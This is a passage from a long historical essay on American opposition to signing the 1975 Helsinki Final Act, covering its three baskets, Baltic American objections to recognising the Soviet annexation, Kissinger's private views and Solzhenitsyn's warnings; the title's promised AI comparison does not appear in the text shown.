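# Opposition in the United States and the West to signing the Helsinki Final Act, and what it suggests for agreements with rivals on AI

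## What was signed at Helsinki, and why Americans cared about Eastern Europe's borders

The Helsinki Final Act is a declaration of principles and intentions for relations among the states of Europe and North America. The leaders of 35 countries, including Gerald Ford of the United States and Leonid Brezhnev of the Soviet Union, signed it in Helsinki on 1 August 1975, ending two years of talks called the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (the Conference for short). The signatories made political commitments on matters ranging from borders and army manoeuvres to trade, family visits and journalists' visas. The Final Act is not a treaty, so the US Senate never voted on it and no court could enforce it.

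Ford signed despite strong opposition at home. Organisations of Americans with roots in Eastern Europe, conservatives in both parties and much of the press argued that his signature would legitimise borders and governments that the Soviet Union had imposed by force. Much of their case rested on the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 and the Yalta conference of 1945.

### The Soviet proposal and the talks, 1954 to 1975

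The Second World War ended in Europe without a peace treaty with Germany. The Soviet Union had moved its own frontier west. Poland had lost its eastern provinces and received German land up to the rivers Oder and Neisse in return. Germany soon split into a western democracy and an eastern communist state. The Soviet government wanted other governments to accept all these changes as final.

On 10 February 1954 in Berlin, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed a European security treaty to his American, British and French counterparts. CVCE's *Draft general European Treaty on collective security in Europe* (2013) describes a fifty-year pact open to every European state. Members would treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and would join no alliance whose purposes ran against the pact. The United States and communist China could send observers. Most of the occupying troops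 would leave Germany within six months. Western governments rejected the plan, largely because it left out the United States and Canada. The Helsinki Commission, the US body that monitors compliance with the Final Act, concludes in *The Helsinki Process* (2024) that Moscow hoped to divide Washington from its allies and keep West Germany out of NATO.

Molotov's draft had no clause on frontiers, but American Diplomacy's *Helsinki and Human Rights* (2014) puts recognition of the post-war borders first among the Soviet motives, and by 1969 that aim was explicit. On 17 March 1969 the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, appealed from Budapest for a European conference. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Meeting* (1969) shows a delegate quoting the key passage in Geneva two weeks later. In it, the Pact said that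 European security required the inviolability of all existing frontiers, including the Oder-Neisse line and the border between the two German states. It also called on West Germany to give up its claim to represent the whole German nation.

The appeal came seven months after Warsaw Pact troops had crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia, and French diplomats suspected that Moscow wanted the West to move past the invasion. Poland also wanted a conference. According to Bürgisser and Zala's *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE* (2026), a collection of 104 diplomatic documents from the period, the Polish government saw the conference as a convenient way to secure recognition of the Oder-Neisse line and of East Germany. It resisted limiting the agenda to harmless subjects such as tourism.

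NATO responded cautiously and first wanted progress on Berlin, the most dangerous point of contact between East and West, according to a background paper of 23 July 1975 in the White House files (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE)*, 1975). The four occupying powers signed an agreement on the city in September 1971, and it took effect in June 1972. Meanwhile, West Germany accepted the existing borders in treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970, East Germany in 1972 and Czechoslovakia in 1973. Chancellor Willy Brandt's government negotiated these treaties as part of its *Ostpolitik*, or eastern policy, without giving up the aim of reuniting Germany peacefully.

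President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, expected little from a conference and thought that the Europeans overrated it. They nevertheless agreed to one with Brezhnev at the Moscow summit of May 1972, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* (2008), which introduces the State Department's published records on the subject. The two governments expected the Conference to finish in September 1973, a few months after it began. Foreign ministers opened it in Helsinki on 3 July 1973, but officials then negotiated in Geneva from 18 September 1973 until 21 July 1975. The participants were the United States, Canada and nearly every state in Europe, including Monaco and San Marino but not Albania, which refused to come.

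By the end of the negotiations, few people expected much of the result. In July 1975 Roy Reeve, a young British diplomat in Geneva, wrote a parody of the text in which the participating states wanted it understood that they had committed themselves to nothing. Bürgisser and Zala find no real enthusiasm that summer among diplomats, politicians or the public.

### The three baskets

Delegates sorted their proposals by subject and, according to the Helsinki Commission, literally dropped them into separate baskets. The chapters of the finished text became known as "baskets" too. The Conference decided by consensus, so any participant could hold up the whole document, and each side had to accept clauses it disliked to keep the ones it wanted.

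The first basket concerns security and opens with ten principles. Moscow considered these the most important part of the document, especially the third, the inviolability of frontiers, in which the states promise not to assault one another's borders. Brezhnev also wanted heads of government to sign in person. According to a confidential assessment by NATO (1974), this was because the Soviets believed a summit would complete the international legitimacy of the post-war borders. Western governments denied that the principle amounted to recognition of those borders. With its allies' support, West Germany insisted on the peaceful change clause, which permits border changes by peaceful means and by agreement. The value of that clause became a central point of dispute in 1975.

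The other principles include sovereign equality, the renunciation of force, the self-determination of peoples and, seventh on the list, respect for human rights, "including the freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief". Under the seventh principle, the states also confirm that individuals have a right to know their rights and act upon them. The preamble to the list gives all ten principles "primary significance", so a government could not formally rank the inviolability of frontiers above human rights. But Moscow could cite the sixth principle, non-intervention in internal affairs, against anyone who invoked the seventh.

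The rest of the first basket deals with armies. A state that plans a manoeuvre in Europe with more than 25,000 troops is to tell all the other signatories at least 21 days ahead, and state its purpose, the forces involved, the area and the likely duration. Smaller European countries had pressed for such notice because it lowered the risk that one side would mistake an exercise for an attack, or use one to hide an attack. The scheme was small, as Soviet negotiators had wanted. Under the full text, in the Helsinki Commission's *Helsinki Final Act* (2016), a country that extends beyond Europe need only give notice of manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontiers with other European participants, which left out most of the Soviet Union. The host decides whether to invite foreign observers, and the arrangement "rests upon a voluntary basis".

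The second basket covers trade, industry, science, technology and the environment. The United States had no large aims here. American negotiators mainly took care that nothing in the basket conflicted with the US Trade Act of 1974, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library paper. The signatories recognise that trade can benefit from most-favoured-nation treatment, the ordinary tariff terms a country gives its regular trading partners, but they do not promise it to anyone.

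The third basket was the principal Western demand, and the United States, its allies and the neutral states had to work hard to get it onto the agenda. It covers information, culture, education and what diplomats called human contacts (family reunification, family visits, marriages between citizens of different states, and travel). Much of the wording is soft, with verbs such as "intend" and "encourage". Governments will examine journalists' visa requests "in a favourable spirit" and encourage contracts that gradually increase the number of foreign newspapers on sale. They only express the hope that foreign radio broadcasts will continue to spread. Some clauses are more definite. For instance, a government that expels an accredited foreign journalist has to tell him why, and he may apply to have his case re-examined.

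A short fourth part provides for a meeting in 1977 to review how each signatory had carried out the text. The Soviet Union obtained the principle on frontiers and the summit it had wanted. In return, it accepted a written list of things that its citizens and foreign visitors could ask of it, with no penalty if it refused.

### Détente in trouble, 1974 to spring 1975

The Final Act was a product of détente, the policy of lowering tension with the Soviet Union through negotiation. Nixon and Kissinger had followed it since 1969. At the Moscow summit of 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first agreements to limit strategic nuclear weapons, and a trade agreement followed in October. When Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal in August 1974, Ford continued the policy and kept Kissinger as Secretary of State. Many Americans had already turned against détente. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential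 Library's *A Commitment to Human Rights* describes a widespread feeling by 1975 that it was little more than appeasement.

Trade was the first part to fail. Under the 1972 agreement the Soviet Union was to receive most-favoured-nation tariffs. That same year Moscow had begun charging educated citizens who wanted to emigrate, many of them Jews, a heavy tax for their schooling. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington and Representative Charles Vanik of Ohio, both Democrats, responded with the Jackson-Vanik amendment to the trade bill. It withheld most-favoured-nation tariffs and government credits from communist countries that denied their citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal fee to do so. The president could waive the rule if he had assurances of freer emigration. Ford signed the bill on 3 January 1975. Within two weeks Moscow refused to bring the trade agreement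 into force. It objected to the condition as interference in its internal affairs and was also angry at the low ceiling Congress had set on export credits.

Both camps found support for their views in what followed. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, and Kissinger took this as proof that quiet diplomacy had worked better than public conditions. But the fall had begun in 1974, before the amendment became law. Jackson's supporters concluded that Moscow would never honour a promise on human rights unless it lost something by breaking it. They therefore distrusted agreements like the Final Act, which contained a long list of promises and no penalties.

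The arms talks had also slowed down. In November 1974 Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers for each side. Their negotiators then failed to turn this into a treaty because they could not agree whether American cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber should count toward the ceiling. Separate talks in Vienna on reducing troops in Central Europe, where the Soviet side had the larger forces, had stalled too. NATO noted in 1974 that Soviet officials had implied that a satisfactory end to the Conference would help in Vienna, but the Office of the Historian records that the Ford administration left office in January 1977 without a result there.

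On 30 April 1975, North Vietnamese troops with Soviet weapons took Saigon, the capital of South Vietnam. Kissinger had negotiated a peace agreement between the United States and North Vietnam, which both signed in Paris in January 1973. Saigon's fall had no direct bearing on European borders, but it was awkward for President Ford, who was about to sign another agreement with a communist power on Kissinger's advice.

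### Yalta and the Baltic states

Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin met at Yalta, in Crimea, in February 1945. They agreed to let the Soviet Union keep most of the Polish territory it had seized in 1939 and to compensate Poland with German land. They also agreed that the communist-led government Stalin had installed in Poland should take in other democratic leaders and hold free elections. A joint declaration promised the peoples of liberated Europe governments of their own choice. The Polish government in exile in London, which Washington still recognised, was not represented. In July 1945 the United States recognised the enlarged government in Warsaw instead. The communists who dominated that government rigged the election of January 1947.

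Americans drew opposite conclusions from this. Roosevelt's defenders pointed out that the Red Army already held Poland, so he had given away nothing he possessed, and they blamed Stalin for breaking his word. Many émigrés and a large part of the Republican Party saw Yalta as a surrender, in which a president had given other nations to a dictator, in their absence, in exchange for promises that nobody could enforce. The Republican platform of 1952 promised to repudiate the Yalta commitments, but Dwight Eisenhower did not do so once he was president. In 1959 Congress established Captive Nations Week, which presidents have since proclaimed each July in honour of peoples under communist rule. According to the Helsinki Commission, critics first attacked Helsinki as official recognition of Yalta's legacy. The comparison had some basis, since in 1975 the West was again receiving promises about freedom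 while Soviet troops stayed where they were.

It did blur some differences between countries. Most Polish émigrés wanted Poland to keep the Oder-Neisse line, and objected to the loss of its eastern provinces and to the communist government. The United States had an embassy in Warsaw and dealt with Poland as a sovereign state, while the Baltic countries' existence as states was itself in dispute.

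Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been independent since the end of the First World War. In secret protocols of August and September 1939, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union assigned all three to the Soviet sphere. Soviet troops occupied them in June 1940. In July the occupiers staged elections with a single list of candidates, the new parliaments applied to join the Soviet Union, and in August Moscow admitted them. Sumner Welles, the acting US Secretary of State, condemned the process on 23 July and declared that the United States would not accept territorial change by force or the threat of force. The US government froze Baltic assets in American banks to keep the Soviet Union from taking them. It also continued to accredit the three republics' diplomats, some of whom were still at their posts in 1975.

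Every president from Roosevelt to Ford maintained this non-recognition policy. It did nothing to loosen Soviet control of the three countries, but it had legal and symbolic value. As long as Washington held to it, the annexation remained an unlawful act that a later settlement might undo, and Baltic Americans could say that their countries still existed in law. They feared that a president who signed a promise to respect every frontier in Europe would be abandoning that position.

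## The charge that the Act confirmed Soviet conquests, 1974 to June 1975

The accusation that Ford was about to sign away Eastern Europe spread in the spring of 1975, when the talks in Geneva were almost over and most Americans had heard little about them. The administration had deliberately avoided publicizing the talks. Kissinger had a low opinion of the Conference, and officials saw risks at home in drawing attention to it.

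### Why the administration said so little

While Nixon was still president, Kissinger advised the Syrian foreign minister, Abdul Halim Khaddam, not to worry about the Conference. "If it achieves security, it will be an accident," he said, according to *Historical Documents*, a collection of American diplomatic records. On 15 August 1974, six days after Ford took office, Kissinger told the new president, "We never wanted it but we went along with the Europeans," according to the meeting notes in the Gerald Ford Library's *Ford, Kissinger* (1974). He added that Moscow wanted a substitute for a peace treaty and more or less had one. He dismissed freedom of movement, which Western governments were demanding in the third basket, as meaningless and a gesture to the left. In another conversation with Ford, printed as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he called the provisions on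 human contacts "a total fraud".

The Americans sent a modest delegation to Geneva and let the Europeans run the Conference. At a House subcommittee hearing on 6 May 1975, Benjamin Rosenthal, a Democrat from New York, recalled that the US delegation had for a time been the only one without anyone of ambassadorial rank. Arthur Hartman, the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs, replied that this was one reason Washington had since put an ambassador in charge. The Soviet delegation had at one point included three ambassadors. Hartman also conceded that it was "perfectly true that we have downplayed the meetings" (House Committee on International Relations, *Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe*, 1975).

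One reason was the fear of losing support for American troops in Europe. Since 1966, Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had regularly proposed withdrawing a large part of them. In *Jerry, Don't Go*, a study of the American opposition to the Final Act, the historian Snyder explains that the administration did not want to suggest that the Cold War was ending, because voters might then have seen less reason to pay for troops and weapons. Snyder takes this point from a 1976 article by Harold Russell, a State Department lawyer who had worked on the text in Geneva. Hartman made a similar point at the hearing, where Russell sat beside him, when he asked how governments could keep people interested in defence while encouraging them to believe that tensions were easing.

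Kissinger also had a reason for discretion that he could not give to Congress. *Concluding CSCE, January 1975–July 1975*, a chapter of the State Department's published records, shows that on 16 February 1975 he told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the United States had supported the Soviet view on several issues in the third basket and opposed it on none. He said the United States would keep cooperating, but that domestic politics made it hard to be "too visibly active". Kissinger was flattering a negotiating partner and may have exaggerated. Even so, the remark would have been hard to defend in public, since Hartman was soon claiming credit before Congress for the American part in creating the third basket.

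Reporters could not easily follow the talks, because delegates in Geneva held some 2,500 formal sessions behind closed doors and worked through about 4,700 proposals, drafts and papers. Snyder argues that this left the press uninterested and misinformed, and that the low-profile strategy kept the public from learning what the West might gain. Few Americans knew about the peaceful change clause, or how much Moscow had already obtained on frontiers from West Germany's eastern treaties. When critics began to call the coming document a second Yalta, officials had done almost nothing to explain it.

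### The Baltic American campaign

Americans of Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian descent already had organisations that could mount a campaign. The Joint Baltic American Committee represented all three groups in Washington. WordDisk's *Joint Baltic American National Committee* dates its founding to April 1961. Its Lithuanian member, the Lithuanian American Council, had existed since 1940, and its president in 1975 was Kazys Bobelis, a physician from Illinois. Veterans' associations, local clubs and a separate Lithuanian-American Community also joined the campaign.

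On 27 February 1975 Ford received Bobelis and eight other Baltic Americans at the White House. Representative Edward Derwinski of Illinois, who headed the Republican Party's division for ethnic groups, had proposed the guests. No president had received Baltic activists since John F. Kennedy in February 1962. Ford told his guests that he sympathised with "the plight of the Baltic people", which he knew about from an old friend in Grand Rapids who was among them. According to Snyder, he also repeated that the United States did not recognise Soviet control of the three countries. Snyder relies here on a 1978 article by John Genys, the Lithuanian American Council's representative on the Joint Committee.

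The visit might have reassured Baltic Americans if officials had not tried to hide it. Bill Anderson, a columnist for the *Chicago Tribune*, reported in March that the staff of the National Security Council, which Kissinger ran along with the State Department, had opposed the meeting. They agreed to it on condition that the visitors discuss only domestic matters and avoid publicity. A *Tribune* reporter spotted Derwinski's car beside the council's offices, and the story came out. Anderson wrote that a call from the council's staff then stopped the Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster, from airing an interview with Bobelis. The staff also marked photographs of a smiling Ford with his guests as not for publication. Anderson seldom named his sources, but his columns went into the hearing's appendix, and several organisations repeated the broadcast story in their letters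 to Congress.

Anderson also made a more serious claim on 15 March, when he wrote that Ford was getting advice to drop American recognition of the three Baltic states and that the showdown might come at the Conference that summer. His report alarmed Baltic Americans, and thousands of letters, telegrams and calls followed. Bobelis said more than 6,000 letters and telegrams went to the White House, while the staff there acknowledged about 1,000. The evidence for Anderson's claim is thin. Kissinger's memorandum to Ford on the Baltic states, discussed below, contains no such advice, and on 11 April the State Department told the House committee in writing that the non-recognition policy remained in force.

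American practice gave the campaigners some grounds for suspicion. The US consul general in Leningrad, Joseph Neubert, had visited all three Baltic capitals. He told the *New York Times* in May that US policy had not changed, though he acknowledged that he was in effect the American ambassador to the three republics. He avoided the highest party and government officials and met their deputies. Western diplomats in Leningrad saw a gradual move toward accepting the annexation in fact, if not in law. Lithuanian groups in Illinois, Indiana and New Jersey soon sent similar letters complaining that Washington was "diluting" its policy.

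The campaign's main instrument was a set of resolutions in Congress. They declared that the US delegation should not agree to the Conference recognizing the annexation in any way, and that the United States should continue to refuse recognition itself. The resolutions were not binding, but opponents had no treaty to vote against because the administration did not intend to submit the Final Act to the Senate. By mid-May the Joint Committee counted 89 sponsors in the House and ten in the Senate. The Senate sponsors included Barry Goldwater, Jesse Helms and Strom Thurmond, but also Gaylord Nelson, a liberal Democrat from Wisconsin. In the House, the conservative Philip Crane and the human rights advocate Donald Fraser supported the same text.

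In its letter of 11 April, the State Department agreed with the resolutions' demand about recognition. After that, the practical dispute was over a disclaimer. Baltic Americans wanted the US delegation to state on the record at the Conference itself that nothing in the document altered the American position.

### Kissinger's advice to Ford in April

Ford had asked how the Conference would affect the Baltic groups. A list compiled by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Digital Library includes a note of 25 March 1975 to Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy at the National Security Council, requesting a reply for the president on this. The reply may be Kissinger's undated memorandum in *Impact of European Security Conference on Baltic States*, which addresses questions Ford had raised.

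In the memorandum, Kissinger assured Ford that his signature would not confirm or endorse permanent Soviet control. He presented the peaceful change clause as good news for Baltic Americans. Several senators had asked for assurances that the documents would have no legal force, and the State Department had given them. Kissinger did not expect an emotional debate in the Senate. He did not want a formal review there, because one would make the documents look more like a treaty.

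Kissinger was more candid in conversation. On 9 April he told Ford that he had signed a memorandum on the Baltic states. He said it was technically true that the Conference did not add much to their legal status, but "Practically that is not true—that is why the Soviet Union wants it." The draft contained many references to the sanctity of frontiers. Ford asked whether this would "raise hell with our Baltic friends". Kissinger mentioned the clause on peaceful change but admitted that they might not like it. Ford said they needed to find a way to reassure them. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the debates of that month prints the exchange.

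On 25 April the *Washington Post* asked in an editorial whether any non-communist in the West could give a good reason for sanctifying the existing order in Europe at a summit. It argued that this order let the Kremlin do as it liked in the East while exploiting the openness of the West. Ford raised the criticism with Kissinger the same day. Kissinger questioned the critics' motives instead of answering the argument. He said that advocates of a soft line found it popular to sound tough on Moscow, and that Jews wanted to make the Arabs look like Soviet clients. He then told Ford that there was "nothing in it for us", but that Ford would have to go if the others held a summit.

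Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a close adviser to Kissinger at the State Department, read the situation better. That day he had met officers of the American Jewish Committee, who thought the United States had bargained too weakly over human rights. He told them about the administration's own doubts about the Conference and asked them not to treat its results as legally significant. Afterwards he warned Kissinger that the Conference was becoming the next issue on which "an ethnic coalition plus others will belabor the Administration". He spoke of a coalition because Jewish organisations, which cared mainly about emigration and human rights, and Baltic Americans, who cared about the annexation, now objected to the same document. His reply to the committee's officers also shows how poor a case the administration was making, since he defended the Conference largely by saying how little it mattered.

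### The critics' case

Baltic American organisations and their allies sent the House subcommittee about twenty letters and memoranda between late April and mid-June. Some repeated the rumour that Kissinger was about to recognise the annexation. The better ones made a serious argument that did not depend on the rumour.

The charge arose because the signatories would promise to treat one another's frontiers as inviolable. The Soviet Union's western frontier enclosed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and the draft made no exception for them. Bobelis compared the promise with the Kellogg Pact of the 1920s, in which governments had agreed to settle their disputes only by peaceful means. The Soviet Union and the Baltic states had all joined that pact, but in 1940 the Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states. Bobelis argued that declaring the resulting frontier inviolable without an exception would recognise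 an act of aggression that had broken a similar promise.

Others were more concerned with what Moscow would do with the text. Lithuanian World Review Radio in New York predicted in a commentary that Soviet propaganda would publicise the principle on frontiers and ignore the rest, and that nobody could enforce the clauses on self-determination or human rights. The station objected to putting "a stamp of approval" on Soviet rule, though it expected no war of liberation. Algimantas Gureckas of the Lithuanian-American Community argued that "rights, claims and positions vanish when they are no longer upheld". He thought that Soviet officials would soon claim that the non-recognition policy was incompatible with the Final Act, and that Washington would then have to defend the policy from a weaker position than if it had spoken at the outset.

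Joseph Gaila, the president of the same organisation, argued that Baltic people stood to lose the protection their countries' uncertain status gave them. He said it discouraged Soviet citizens from settling there and made Soviet authorities more cautious about extreme repression, which foreign governments might not regard as an internal matter. He gave no figures for either effect. He could point to resistance in Lithuania, where a nineteen-year-old student, Romas Kalanta, had burned himself to death in the city of Kaunas in May 1972, and two days of riots had followed his funeral.

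On 13 May the Joint Committee's leaders made the most careful version of the charge. They wrote that the declaration would not have the force of a treaty and would not change the Baltic states' legal status. But they argued that Ford's signature, alongside those of 34 other leaders, would mean the United States had accepted the annexation "without officially stating so". Most public attacks on the Final Act did not separate this political argument from the legal one, which the committee had conceded.

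### What the text did to the borders

Whether the Final Act recognised the annexation in law depends mostly on three passages among its ten principles.

In the third principle, the signatories promise not to assault any frontier in Europe and not to demand or carry out the seizure of one another's territory. These are promises about conduct. A government can promise not to attack a frontier without conceding that the frontier is just or that the state behind it has good title to the land, as West Germany had done in its treaties with the East. Hartman told the subcommittee that agreement to the principle would "in no sense constitute formal recognition" of existing frontiers or imply that they could never change. Dante Fascell, the Florida Democrat in the chair, asked whether international law did not already contain the rules on inviolability and peaceful change. Hartman said he hoped so,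 but that they could stand repeating. The United States was thus giving up only the option of changing frontiers by force, which it had already renounced in the UN Charter and which no critic wanted it to use.

The peaceful change clause is in the first principle, on sovereign equality. On 5 April 1974 West Germany accepted a revised Soviet text on the inviolability of frontiers, on the condition that language on peaceful change appear elsewhere among the principles. It then asked Washington to negotiate that language with Moscow. In January 1975 diplomats were still calling it the "floating sentence" because nobody had settled where to put it.

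The wording mattered to the Germans because they wanted to keep reunification possible. An earlier Soviet version had contained the word "only", which made the sentence a restriction on when states could change their frontiers. Kissinger and Gromyko discussed a new formula in Geneva on 17 February 1975, and that evening Gromyko's deputy, Anatoly Kovalev, confirmed that Moscow would accept it without "only". According to his interpreter's translation, the sentence allowed states to change their frontiers "in accordance with international law, by peaceful means and by agreement". The final text adds a comma before those words, so that it first affirms that frontiers can change and then says how.

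*Concluding CSCE, January 1975–July 1975* records Kissinger telling the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, on 30 January that he "couldn't have cared less" about the text, and that changes in Europe would not depend on where a sentence on peaceful change was placed. A few months later the administration was relying on that sentence in its answers to Congress. Hartman told the subcommittee that without some reference to peaceful change, the Western Europeans, and possibly the United States, might well have refused to go to a final conference.

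The clause was less useful to the Baltic states than to Germany. Changing a frontier by agreement required Moscow's consent, and in 1975 there was no prospect of that. The clause also fitted their claim badly, because the United States held that the annexation had never been lawful, so restoring Estonia's independence would not alter a lawful Soviet frontier. But the clause did prevent anyone from reading "inviolable" as "permanent", which was enough to defeat the claim that the signatories had declared the borders of 1945 final.

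The third passage, in the fourth principle on territorial integrity, is the closest to the American doctrine of 1940. The signatories promise not to subject each other's territory to military occupation, or acquire it by force or the threat of force, in breach of international law, and not to recognise any such occupation or acquisition as legal. Sumner Welles had applied the same rule to the Baltic states. The principle does not condemn the events of 1940, because it covers future acts and the territory of participating states, which the three countries were not. Still, a promise not to recognise conquests is hard to read as recognition of one. Hartman also pointed to the principle of self-determination. He said the United States rejected the annexation because the Baltic peoples had never freely chosen it, and would now have one more agreed text to cite.

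### Three devices that kept it from being a treaty

American negotiators, with some British and West German support, had insisted throughout the talks on language showing that the Final Act created no legal obligations. On 21 July 1975 Denis Clift of the National Security Council staff described the results in a draft memorandum for Ford, which appears in *Helsinki Summit, July 20–August 8, 1975*, another chapter of the State Department's records.

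The signatories stated in the Final Act that they would not register it with the United Nations. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement, so this implied that the Final Act was neither. The Conference also adopted a letter for the Finnish government to send to the UN Secretary-General. It asked him to circulate the Final Act to member states but not to register it, and stated that neither the Final Act nor the documents mentioned in it were "treaties or international agreements". Clift called the letter an indirect disclaimer. Just above their signatures, the leaders declared themselves conscious of the "high political importance" of the results and determined to act in accordance with them, but they did not say that the text bound them.

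The letter is the main evidence that the Act was not a treaty. Governments sometimes fail to register a real treaty, and it still binds them, so non-registration alone would prove little. A joint statement by all the participants that they have not made a treaty is much harder to dismiss. But *Awaiting the Belgrade Conference* (1977), published in a Lithuanian émigré quarterly, still described the Final Act's legal status as controversial.

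The critics had one good legal reply, which was that a document without binding force can still count as evidence that a government has abandoned a claim. The administration took this possibility seriously where its own rights were at stake. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union still held occupation rights in Berlin and in Germany as a whole, and East Germany was now negotiating as a sovereign equal. Russell told the subcommittee that some formulations "could be considered a waiver of a legal position", and that it was prudent to put an explicit reservation on the record. Derwinski argued that if Berlin needed a written reservation in a document with no legal force, so did the Baltic states. Hartman promised to examine how the government might connect such a statement more directly with the results of the conference.

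Hartman doubted that every delegation would interpret every decision, and he saw disadvantages in emphasizing principles on which Moscow could make its own unilateral statements. He also thought that too much legal care might suggest that the document was a legal one. His arguments explain why the government hesitated, but Derwinski had shown that it was treating the two cases differently.

The omission still did not amount to recognition. Governments recognise a territorial change when they intend to, and Washington had said in its letter of 11 April and in Hartman's testimony that it did not intend to. Ford said the same on 25 July, before he left for Europe. Under the Final Act's tenth principle, the signatories also note that the Act does not affect their existing rights and obligations. The charge that Ford's signature would ratify the Soviet conquests in law was wrong, and the most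 careful of the Baltic American leaders had said so in May.

### What the ceremony could still give Moscow

The political charge is stronger, partly because American officials accepted much of it. When Fascell asked what the Russians wanted, Hartman answered that they had failed to get a peace treaty that would write the status quo into international law, and so had looked for a conference that would "give some impression in that respect". Hartman knew of no sure way to stop Soviet officials from quoting the sentence on frontiers without mentioning peaceful change. Kissinger had privately conceded on 9 April that the Conference mattered in practice. Neither man thought that the legal safeguards would keep Brezhnev from presenting the ceremony as acceptance of the post-war order.

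The ceremony was also the part of the bargain that the West could still, in theory, have withheld. Hartman told the subcommittee in May that the United States had made no final commitment to a summit and that any commitment would depend on satisfactory results. In January, however, Kissinger had told Callaghan that the West had "given it all away already", though he still wanted an escape route in case Moscow became difficult. In a private talk with Gromyko on 16 February, he agreed to a summit and left only the date open. Hartman may not have known this, since the record of the conversation lists only Gromyko, Kissinger, an interpreter and a note-taker. Kissinger had therefore largely conceded the president's attendance, which some members of Congress still hoped to use as leverage.

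Kissinger's usual defence was that Moscow gained nothing new. Snyder, citing the historian Jussi Hanhimäki, quotes him as saying that "the borders were legally established long ago." This was a fair defence in the case of Poland and Germany, because West Germany had already accepted the existing lines and a declaration at Helsinki added little except more signatures. But it didn't address the Baltic states, where the whole value of the non-recognition policy lay in repeating that Moscow had no lawful border.

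Fascell, who sympathised with the Baltic states, doubted that any statement of principles would change their situation for better or worse. Once a state had incorporated a people, he said, nothing short of armed conflict was likely to undo it. Hartman thought that the Conference might, on balance, favour the West. It had drawn much public attention to subjects that Moscow did not want aired, and he suspected that those who first proposed it would not do so again. Once Moscow had signed, American officials taking up the case of a divided family could also point to a public standard and say that Moscow was not living up to it. In May 1975 this was only a hope, and it depended on Western governments being willing to complain.

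In June the *New York Times* was sceptical of the same exchange. It argued that Moscow would get its summit at once, while the West would wait years to learn whether the Soviet Union would carry out its "own vague promises". In Tallinn and Riga, groups calling themselves the Estonian and Latvian Democrats addressed a memorandum to all the participating governments. It was dated 17 June, the thirty-fifth anniversary of the Soviet occupation, and the journal *Lituanus* printed it that autumn as the *Estonian and Latvian Memorandum to the Conference on Security and Cooperation* (1975). In Washington, the Joint Baltic American Committee was still asking Fascell on 16 June when his subcommittee would act on the resolutions.

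## Solzhenitsyn's warnings and the meeting Ford refused, June and July 1975

The Baltic American leaders had sponsors in Congress and a careful legal argument, but they were little known outside their own communities. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, one of the most famous writers alive, told American trade unionists in Washington on 30 June 1975 that the agreement being negotiated in Geneva was "the funeral of Eastern Europe". Ford had declined to meet him that day, and over the next three weeks the refusal drew more attention than the speech.

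### Why his word carried weight

Solzhenitsyn was a 26-year-old artillery captain when the Soviet authorities arrested him in 1945 for disparaging Stalin in a letter. He spent eight years in prisons and labour camps and then lived in internal exile. In 1962, when censorship was partly relaxed, a Moscow magazine published *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, his short novel about a camp prisoner. He won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1970 but did not travel to the ceremony, because he had no guarantee that the government would let him return.

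*The Gulag Archipelago*, Solzhenitsyn's history of the Soviet camps, began to appear in Paris in December 1973. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed him on 7 January 1974. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, called the book "not a work of art but a political document" and said he had been raising the problem of Solzhenitsyn since 1965. Nikolai Podgorny asked whether they could find a country to take Solzhenitsyn without his consent, according to the transcript in the Bukovsky Archive's *Imprison Solzhenitsyn or deport him?* (2016). The government expelled him on 13 February.

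He could therefore describe the Soviet system as a former prisoner, and Soviet leaders had shown how much they feared him. As a Russian, he had no lost homeland to reclaim, so he was hard to dismiss as an émigré lobbyist. Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina reminded Ford in a letter that the US Senate had voted unanimously to proclaim Solzhenitsyn an honorary citizen (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *Solzhenitsyn, Alexander*, 1975).

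### The argument of the two speeches

Solzhenitsyn's hosts were the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and its president, George Meany. The federation was strongly anti-communist and refused all contact with the official Soviet unions. Solzhenitsyn spoke at its banquet in Washington on 30 June and again in New York on 9 July. His *Warning to the West* contains both speeches.

Solzhenitsyn began with a history of concessions. The United States had recognised the Soviet government in 1933, after a famine that by his count had killed six million people in Ukraine. It then allied with Stalin and, from Yalta onwards, signed "one capitulation after another". He said the West had surrendered more in the thirty years since the war than any defeated country had. His latest example was the Vietnam truce, which he said the average Soviet citizen had recognised as a way to let the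 North take the South when it chose. He added that Western companies had built up Soviet industry, and that some American firms had exhibited the latest police surveillance equipment in Moscow. He thought the KGB had needed only two or three nights to copy it.

Solzhenitsyn believed that every retreat made the next one easier, because people came to want peace and quiet above all else. He thought firmness had worked in the defence of Berlin in 1948, the war in Korea and the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, none of which had led to a world war.

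Solzhenitsyn's history was incomplete. He said that the West had silently recognised the annexation of the Baltic states at Yalta, although Washington had refused to recognise it since 1940. He told a story in which Lenin predicts that capitalists will sell the rope to hang themselves, but nobody has traced that prediction to Lenin's writings. He also did not mention that Soviet troops had left Austria in 1955 under a negotiated treaty. His examples show that Moscow often backed down when it met resistance, but not that every agreement with it was a surrender.

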